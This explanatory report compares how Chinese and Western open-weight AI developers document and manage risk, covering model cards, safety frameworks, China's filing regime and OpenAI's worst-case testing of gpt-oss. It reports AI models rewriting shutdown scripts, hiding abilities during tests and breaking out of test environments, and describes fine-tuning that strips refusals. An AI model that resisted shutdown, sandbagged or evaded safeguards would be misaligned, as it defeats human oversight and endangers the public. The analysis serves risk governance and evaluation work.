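# Safety documentation and risk commitments of Chinese and Western open-weight AI developers

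## What a safety record for a downloadable model consists of

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit open weights with spreading research and control more widely. They also note that a developer that releases weights cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or stop anyone from altering them. Most developers publish some safety material with the weights, whether test results, a policy, a filter or legal terms, and together these form the model's safety record. Chinese and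 Western developers differ a good deal in how much of this material they publish, and observers disagree about what the difference means.

### The developers and where they stand

Five Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba's cloud division makes the Qwen models, which come in many sizes. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and MiniMax both began with closed models and turned to open releases after R1, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The Chinese lead in open-weight models is recent. Many of these laboratories first built on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

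The main Western developers of open-weight models are Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, Google has its Gemma family and NVIDIA its Nemotron models. Meta followed Llama with Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Some of these companies keep their strongest models closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta held back Muse Wonder, a more advanced system than the one it opened. The Chinese developer Moonshot, by contrast, released the weights of its flagship. Comparisons of open releases therefore often match a Chinese developer's best model with a Western developer's second best.

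*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

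These figures depend on when the lag is measured, because it grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap has not closed steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the following year. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Performance also varies widely between skills, which a single number does not show. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on one software engineering test but lost by 35.7 to 61.2 on a scientific computing test. The lag matters for safety because it approximates the time between an ability's first appearance behind a company's filters and its appearance without them, though the lag for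 a particular dangerous skill may be shorter or longer than average.

### The parts of the record

A **model card** is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its use, performance and limits. Only some cards include safety test results. Meta put detailed safety results in the card for Muse Spark Open and promised a fuller evaluation report later (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). A card commits its developer to public claims that others can try to reproduce, but it does not show tests the developer ran and left out. A developer whose card has no safety results may have tested the model extensively or not at all. Even full cards tend to omit details that researchers need. Casper and colleagues note that filtering dangerous material out of training data made models safer in some studies but not in one on gpt-oss. They found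 it hard to say why, partly because model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy naming severe risks, the thresholds at which they become unacceptable, and what the developer will do at each threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its closed model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. The finding required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. A safety framework lets outsiders check a developer's conduct against rules written in advance. It does not show that the thresholds are set correctly, and the company that wrote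 them usually also decides whether a model has crossed one. For example, Meta's announcement that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" reports Meta's own assessment of its model under its own policy.

Frameworks depend on **dangerous-capability evaluations**, which test whether a model can give substantial help with severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Moonshot ran one on Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model receives a program's source code (the Linux kernel's, for example), the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model must then get the machine to run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. The released model succeeded in 81% of tasks within three attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, succeeded in 33.3%,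 according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Success on such a test is strong evidence of a capability, because the model has already done the task, such as writing a working exploit. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since a tester with better tools, more attempts or further training of the model might have succeeded. The test also doesn't measure whether the model would refuse the same task if a stranger asked for it. How much a result can be trusted also depends on who holds the test. Moonshot maintains that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but Maier observes that the comparison used an internal benchmark that nobody outside the company can check.

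A **safeguard evaluation** tests whether a model or service declines to give harmful help, whatever it is capable of. The tester sends a set of harmful requests and measures the compliance rate, which is the share the model answers. If it answers 30 requests out of 500, the rate is 6%. Many testers add jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and these usually raise the rate. The result depends on the choice of requests, their language, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, so rates from two developers' own tests are seldom comparable. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model poses little danger, because a very capable model that refuses 99 requests in 100 may still give dangerous help with the other one. A weak model that answers everything may give little real help. For open-weight models, the rate describes only the version tested. Casper and colleagues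 cite research in which additional training, sometimes on harmless material, brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe as released.

Some developers also release a **guard model**, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Whoever runs the main model can use the guard to screen either or both and block what it flags. Publishing a guard gives a small company hosting the model a filter it might not have built itself, but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release with open weights but trivial for a user to disable.

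The last part of the record is the **usage licence**, the legal terms attached to the download. Amazon's licence for Ergo permits commercial use and modification, but a company that offers the model to others through an API needs a separate contract once its total revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months. The licence also bans deliberate circumvention of the model's safeguards. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article published on a German AI site the day after the release, reported that variants with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A licence states which uses a developer forbids. It may restrain a business with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but someone planning a crime has little reason to respect it, and it provides no evidence about what anonymous users do.

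### What travels with a download

Whether any of these protections reaches the user depends on where the model runs. Suppose someone uses Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models, and asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. Ergo may refuse because its developers trained it to. This is a model-level safeguard, and it is part of the weights. Amazon may also stop the request with a system-level safeguard that it runs around the model, such as a filter on prompts and answers, a monitor for patterns of abuse, or a rule that suspends the account. The host decides how thorough these system-level safeguards are.

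Now suppose that the same person downloads Ergo to a private server. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and, according to KIberblick, needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. That is too much for a hobby project, but a modest company could rent the machines. At first the copy refuses the same kinds of requests as the model on Bedrock, but it runs without Amazon's filters and account controls, and Amazon never sees the requests. The user can then fine-tune the model, training it further on a comparatively small set of examples until it stops refusing, or download a variant that someone else has already fine-tuned this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently laborious.

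A commercial host that did not make the model falls between these two situations. Several companies, including Together AI and Fireworks, offer Muse Spark Open through their own services, and each can apply its own filters or none. Meta also promotes the model as able to run on two desktop computers, in which case there is no host.

The difference also matters when something goes wrong after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can partly make up for this by releasing in stages. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in late October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1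 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, which gave it less than two weeks to decide to withhold them.

What a safeguard evaluation measures also depends on where the model runs. A test through the developer's service measures the model's refusals and the service's filters together, while a test on downloaded weights measures only the refusals. If a developer publishes only the combined figure for an open-weight model, that figure doesn't apply to the many users who run the weights without those filters.

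### Disclosure, practice and behaviour

People arguing about safety records often confuse disclosure, practice and behaviour. *Disclosure* is what a developer publishes, including model cards, frameworks and test results. *Practice* is what the developer did, including the tests it ran, the data it removed and the releases it delayed. *Behaviour* is what the model does when someone uses it. The three often go together, since a company that tests carefully has more to publish and more chances to fix what it finds. Hypothetical cases show how they can differ.

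A developer's safety practice, its disclosure and its model's behaviour can differ in quality. One developer might spend two months testing whether its model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, find that it could not, and publish only coding scores, leaving its careful testing undisclosed. A second might run no safety tests but train its model partly on answers from a closed model that refuses dangerous requests. Its model could then learn to refuse them too, although nobody at the company worked on this. A third might publish a long model card that accurately reports a 1% rate of compliance with dangerous requests in English, while the model answers half of the same requests in Hausa. That disclosure would be honest but a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

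Open weights change which of these an outsider can verify. Anyone with enough computing power can test a downloaded model's behaviour, and competitors do. Moonshot, for example, ran its exploit test on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and reported a score of 85.7%. Practice is much harder to inspect. Moonshot reports that it removed security-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro. Independent testers can try the released model on similar tasks, but to confirm what removing the material achieved, they would need the other version, which Moonshot did not release.

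The disagreement over Chinese and Western safety records is largely about how much can be inferred from a developer's disclosures about its practices, and from its practices about how its models behave. One view is that Western open releases are safer because their developers test them for severe risks and document the results. Another is that Chinese developers manage risk under different rules, including a requirement that public generative AI services register with China's internet regulator before launch, so a model card with little safety information is poor evidence that the developer took few precautions. A third view is that a developer's safeguards matter little wherever it is based, because anyone who has the weights can remove them.

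## The case that Western open releases are safer because they are tested and documented

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so people who consider Western open releases safer argue that testing has to come first. The tests also have to cover what a determined attacker could turn the model into, because its refusals may not last long after release. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the safety results and hold the developer to the same standard at its next release, but only if it publishes those results and not just coding scores.

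OpenAI applied this principle to gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes an attacker could realistically make to the model, including further training. The card and its companion research paper are the best evidence for this view. American politicians have made a different case, which concerns Chinese developers more than Western ones.

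### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). In the foreword, they argue that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly "answer to Beijing". They compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a 5-billion-dollar programme to remove it.

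The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news summary of the report, gives the example of Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. When a model is renamed, whether it is Chinese or American, the original model card is of little use to customers because they don't know which card to look up.

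The chairmen's most serious evidence concerns cyberattacks. They write that in September 2026 an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, called Z.ai's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen also report that it took only about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

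This is good reason to worry about Z.ai's release, even though the American developer competes with Z.ai. It is weaker evidence that a Western developer would have released something safer. Removing refusals takes few resources for open-weight models in general, and OpenAI's own researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals almost to zero. The inquiry's scope also limits the evidence. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, lists the inquiry's subjects as the origins of the Chinese models, their data and training, possible copying from American models, and how companies acquire them. An inquiry like that can find faults in Chinese models without showing that American open-weight models lack them.

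The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Bot Mutiny mentions their example, in which independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to politically sensitive topics. A standard set of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this kind of flaw, so a developer in any country could publish a long and honest model card without discovering it.

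The chairmen's twelve recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, a list of the AI components in each product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies to ignore safety when a cheaper product is available. If Montgomery is right, publishing test results will attract few customers, and whether developers publish them will depend on laws and the developers' own policies.

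### How OpenAI tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss

OpenAI judged gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The relevant threshold was "High", the level below "Critical". In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework commits OpenAI to adequate safeguards for highly capable models, but filters and account bans don't reach downloaded copies, so a High rating would have been hard to reconcile with publishing the weights.

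OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in its ordinary form and found it below High in all three categories. It also ran safeguard evaluations on both sizes and compared the results with those of its closed model o4-mini. On a standard set of forbidden requests, both models generally came within one or two points of o4-mini, but OpenAI concedes that this set has become too easy to measure further progress. On a harder set that imitates long, realistic conversations, the gpt-oss models tended to do better than o4-mini, although the smaller one did worse on requests about illegal or violent acts. Their resistance to known jailbreaks was similar to o4-mini's.

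The less flattering results OpenAI published make the favourable ones easier to believe, and some are more useful to a company that plans to host the model. Both gpt-oss versions were worse than o4-mini at following a host's instructions, such as keeping a password secret, when a user tried to override them. OpenAI also warns hosts not to show users the unfiltered reasoning the models write out before answering. It chose not to train that reasoning to look safe because such training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. On a set of questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

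### The worst-case version

None of these tests covers an attacker who retrains the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate what such an attacker could do. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

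OpenAI compared the results with human experts' scores on several biology tests. In the table, "All models" includes the altered gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

| Test | Task | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Answer questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused; the worst-case version beat the experts |
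| Virology troubleshooting | Work out what went wrong in virology experiments | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | All models scored between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix an error planted in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | All models scored lower than both |
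| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All models scored lower |

The first row shows why OpenAI did this. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and anyone looking only at that version might have concluded that it had no knowledge useful to an attacker. With the refusals removed, it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the web browser.

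OpenAI's conclusion that the model stayed below High in biology depends heavily on the last two rows. The altered model could answer difficult written questions, but it was poor at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. This result is reassuring if novices usually get stuck at that stage, but less so if they get stuck earlier, for instance in choosing a method or finding materials. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after the review, supports the same conclusion using procedures that a model could not have seen online.

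The hacking version improved much less. In OpenAI's tests, it scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks, and no model could complete an attack on any of them unaided. The model never refused the hacking tasks even before the extra training, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

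Repeated attempts could partly make up for these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They think so many failures would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. But a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own computers could manage that many attempts.

### The comparison with models already available

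OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to see whether it would add much to the biological help that people could already get from open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. The Qwen and Kimi models came out during the testing, after SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had run further tests with OpenAI. In those further tests, the altered gpt-oss scored on average about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

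OpenAI acknowledges that its comparison was uneven. It gave gpt-oss extra training, and a browser in most of the tests, but did not retrain the Chinese models. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to an attacker's capabilities. This error makes OpenAI's case for release look weaker than it was.

The reasoning is harder to defend. All three comparison models were Chinese, so OpenAI justified its release partly by pointing out that Chinese developers had already published models of similar ability. A Chinese developer could later point to gpt-oss in the same way. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to High or Critical, so they recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. This reliance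 on Chinese models also complicates the claim that Western releases are safer.

### Who checked the work

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method for building the worst-case version. They received an early draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. As a result, it added training data on laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test. The card describes the three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected and gives its reasons.

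The review improved the tests, but OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged the results. It concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI published the weights. Because OpenAI also published its reasoning and evidence, outsiders can check them and notice inconsistencies. For example, OpenAI reports in the card that no model completed any simulated attack even with hints, while Wallace and colleagues report complete failure only when the models had no hints. They tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

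Checking the scores is harder. OpenAI withheld the altered versions because attackers could use them, and some of its biology questions are private. An outside laboratory could download gpt-oss and build its own worst-case version, but it would need a large budget and a lot of skill. OpenAI altered only the larger model, and only for biology and hacking. It left out self-improvement because it thought the model was far from High and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

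Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model can do. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. OpenAI's researchers had expertise and training software that few attackers could match in August 2025, but later attackers will have better tools.

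### Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Amazon

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI present their approach as a departure from earlier Western practice. They cite the 2024 reports on Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of estimating possible harm from how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. They object that such tests measure only the released version. gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form biology questions, so it would have looked harmless too if judged by that score. Both Google and Meta have released newer models since, but the criticism shows that a Western developer could publish a detailed safety report without addressing the risk that most distinguishes open weights from closed ones.

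Meta released Muse Spark Open with safety results in its card but left the fuller evaluation report for later. Because the weights are already public, criticism of that report can influence Meta's next model but comes too late for this one. With gpt-oss, reviewers commented before the release, while OpenAI still had time to add tests. Meta concluded that its model met its release thresholds. To check that conclusion as closely as they can check OpenAI's on gpt-oss, readers would need to know whether Meta tried to remove the model's refusals and train it for harmful uses, and how hard it tried.

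How much such testing matters depends on what a model can do, and Western open models differ enormously in capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line, Amazon reported scores of 0.0 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, 5.1 for Muse Spark Open and 46.2 for Ergo. Among the Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 scored 36.9 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3. A model that can't complete ordinary command-line tasks is unlikely to run a complicated cyberattack alone, however little its developer has tested it. Some Western releases may therefore be less dangerous than Chinese ones simply because they are less capable. These scores need some caution because Amazon ran its competitors' models itself, and NVIDIA might have got better results from Nemotron. Nemotron also scored 78.7 on a test of professional work, not far below Ergo's 86.2, so its failure at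 the command line doesn't show that it would be equally poor at answering questions about biology.

Ergo's abilities make severe-risk testing more important for it than for Nemotron. Amazon ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks the company reports. According to KIberblick, Amazon states in Ergo's licence that it neither designed nor tested the model for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Anyone who uses the model for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, test the system and inform the people who use it.

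Those terms cover customers who are trying to use Ergo properly. A bank can test its own lending system before switching it on, but it has no reason to test whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital. Amazon was in the best position to test for that before it published the weights. Judging that risk requires results under Amazon's own safety framework, including tests on a version of Ergo trained to stop refusing, because Ergo's coding scores and licence are not evidence about it.

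## The case that Chinese developers manage risk under different rules

In February 2026, The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reported industry insiders' argument that Chinese companies reduce the risks of AI in their own way and shouldn't be judged by Western standards. The argument depends on developers having different audiences to convince. OpenAI published its evidence on gpt-oss for anyone to judge, but a Chinese company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before it opens a chatbot to the public, so some of its safety evidence goes to officials. A Chinese model card that lists only coding scores may therefore leave out safety evidence that the company gave to the regulator.

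Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host, offers a similar explanation after spending two weeks in China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes companies that deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. Several Chinese companies promised under the Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks and never did. His best guess is that companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. He still calls the missing frameworks a real failure and accepts that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones. He agreed not to name the people he spoke to, so his account is hard to check.

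The regulator has shown that it can restrain companies. Labenz recounts that it kept Chinese companies from launching their chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the rules.

A company can comply with regulations and still neglect risks the rules don't cover. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work and that most computing power went into training, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

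A prediction by Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, weakens another defence of light testing, which is that Chinese models are too far behind to add much danger. In January 2026 Tang suggested that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). But by June he was telling Elon Musk that China would have a model equal to Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic had held Mythos back as too dangerous, so a developer that expects to match it can't also justify light testing by saying that its models are behind.

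### How filing works

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and other agencies issued in July 2023. It applies to companies that offer the public in China a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. A bank that uses a model only for its own staff doesn't have to file. The final rules were narrower than the draft. Companies had to keep a system's output within China's information controls only if the general public could see it, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

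The company prepares its application using a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes its main requirements. The company must filter its training data, label data by set methods and test its model against 31 risks. The risks fall into five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, endangering national security or promoting terrorism
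- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and health
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters, such as medical advice

To test for these risks, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every language and type of content the service offers, and updates it at least once a month. It also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The pass marks below come from the technical document that the standards committee issued in February 2024. The national standard builds on that document.

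| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on the listed risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A company that samples 1,000 general questions can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers. A model that refuses every sensitive question would fail the last test, because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

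The company sends its results and supporting documents to the provincial office of the CAC. If the provincial office approves, the national office does its own review and adds the service to a public register. Another company that builds an app on the registered model usually completes a simpler local registration.

Filing is a real hurdle because the company has to run the tests and convince officials who can keep its product off the market, whereas OpenAI's own advisory group made the final judgement on gpt-oss. But the filing tests mostly cover different dangers. Colville notes that political violations come first on the list of risks. One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, some of which check whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. Researchers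 at the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group found in July 2026 that officials were building political requirements into more of China's technical standards for generative AI, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

Filing tests evaluate safeguards by checking what a service answers and refuses. They don't measure what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. The 2024 document included a request that developers pay attention to systems that deceive people or copy themselves, and to people who use AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. A developer could therefore complete its filing without running a dangerous-capability evaluation.

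### Filing does not cover published weights

Labenz found that Chinese regulation applies to the service, not the model. A developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face, without running a public service in China, does not have to file. But the five main Chinese developers all offer chatbots there, so officials have probably reviewed some version of most of their leading models, as a service with the company's filters switched on.

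In late November 2026, Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without the provider's protections and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who runs the weights privately uses the model without those protections.

Some of what developers do to satisfy the regulator remains in the released weights. Colville asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which he accessed through an outside service, OpenRouter, still gave a stock answer about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 answered similarly, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some Uyghur programmes along with government-backed ones. Filing can therefore affect a downloaded model's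 behaviour, but these answers don't show how it would respond to a request for help with a pathogen.

Defenders of regulating the service argue that almost everyone uses the largest Chinese models through a company's product, so officials concentrate on the company. These models have around a trillion parameters, and Labenz heard that nobody in a mental health crisis is going to run one on a laptop. A senior engineer at Z.ai made a similar point about national security, telling Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run these models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

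That works better for suicide or fraud than for cyberattacks, because a criminal group doesn't need millions of users and can rent machines that run a very large model. Labenz also thinks Chinese officials overlook other countries. They believe they could withdraw a dangerous model at home by pressing cloud companies to drop it, removing it from websites and perhaps tracing secret operators by their electricity use. No other government has that much control, so the weights would remain available everywhere else even if China managed to recall them within its own borders.

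### Severe risks in the official frameworks

In the AI Safety Governance Framework, Chinese officials discuss the severe risks that filing does not test for. A standards committee, TC260, has updated the framework every year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. It lists risks and recommended responses for the whole country, unlike a company's safety framework, which covers the company's own models.

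*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025, with the first version. TC260 added a warning that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also called for "circuit breakers" to stop a system in extreme situations and for people to keep the final decision at critical stages.

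Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that flaws in an open model could spread to the many products built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. To deal with the spread of flaws, it proposed stronger assessment of them, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 2.0 set no threshold above which developers should not publish weights.

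TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Research institutes and companies helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the section on unreliable safeguards, TC260 criticises closed models because one company sets rules that outsiders can't easily audit. It also warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that nobody can repair every copy. American critics of Chinese open weights make much the same complaint about open models.

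The TC260 committee says more about loss of control than many Western readers might expect. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid their abilities once they recognised a test, or broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems to get better scores. It also warns that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks. Yet it calls innovation the first priority, and it promises to study common rules for catastrophic risks, which suggests that it doesn't think those rules exist yet.

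Other official texts show concern about AI risk. China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that Xi distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which may show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

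None of this obliges a developer to run a test. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview printed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 isn't mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. That could put real pressure on a company that talks to its regulator every week, though outsiders can't see how often officials apply version 3.0 or to which risks.

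Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and China has already done this with rules on labelling AI-generated content. But the CAC has preferred to issue annual updates rather than new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law also mentioned AI but created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

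### Proposals to sort open weights into tiers

Chinese legal scholars have proposed a more direct control, allowing or barring publication according to what a model can do. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier version that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would file basic, general-purpose technology and then release it freely. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not release core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

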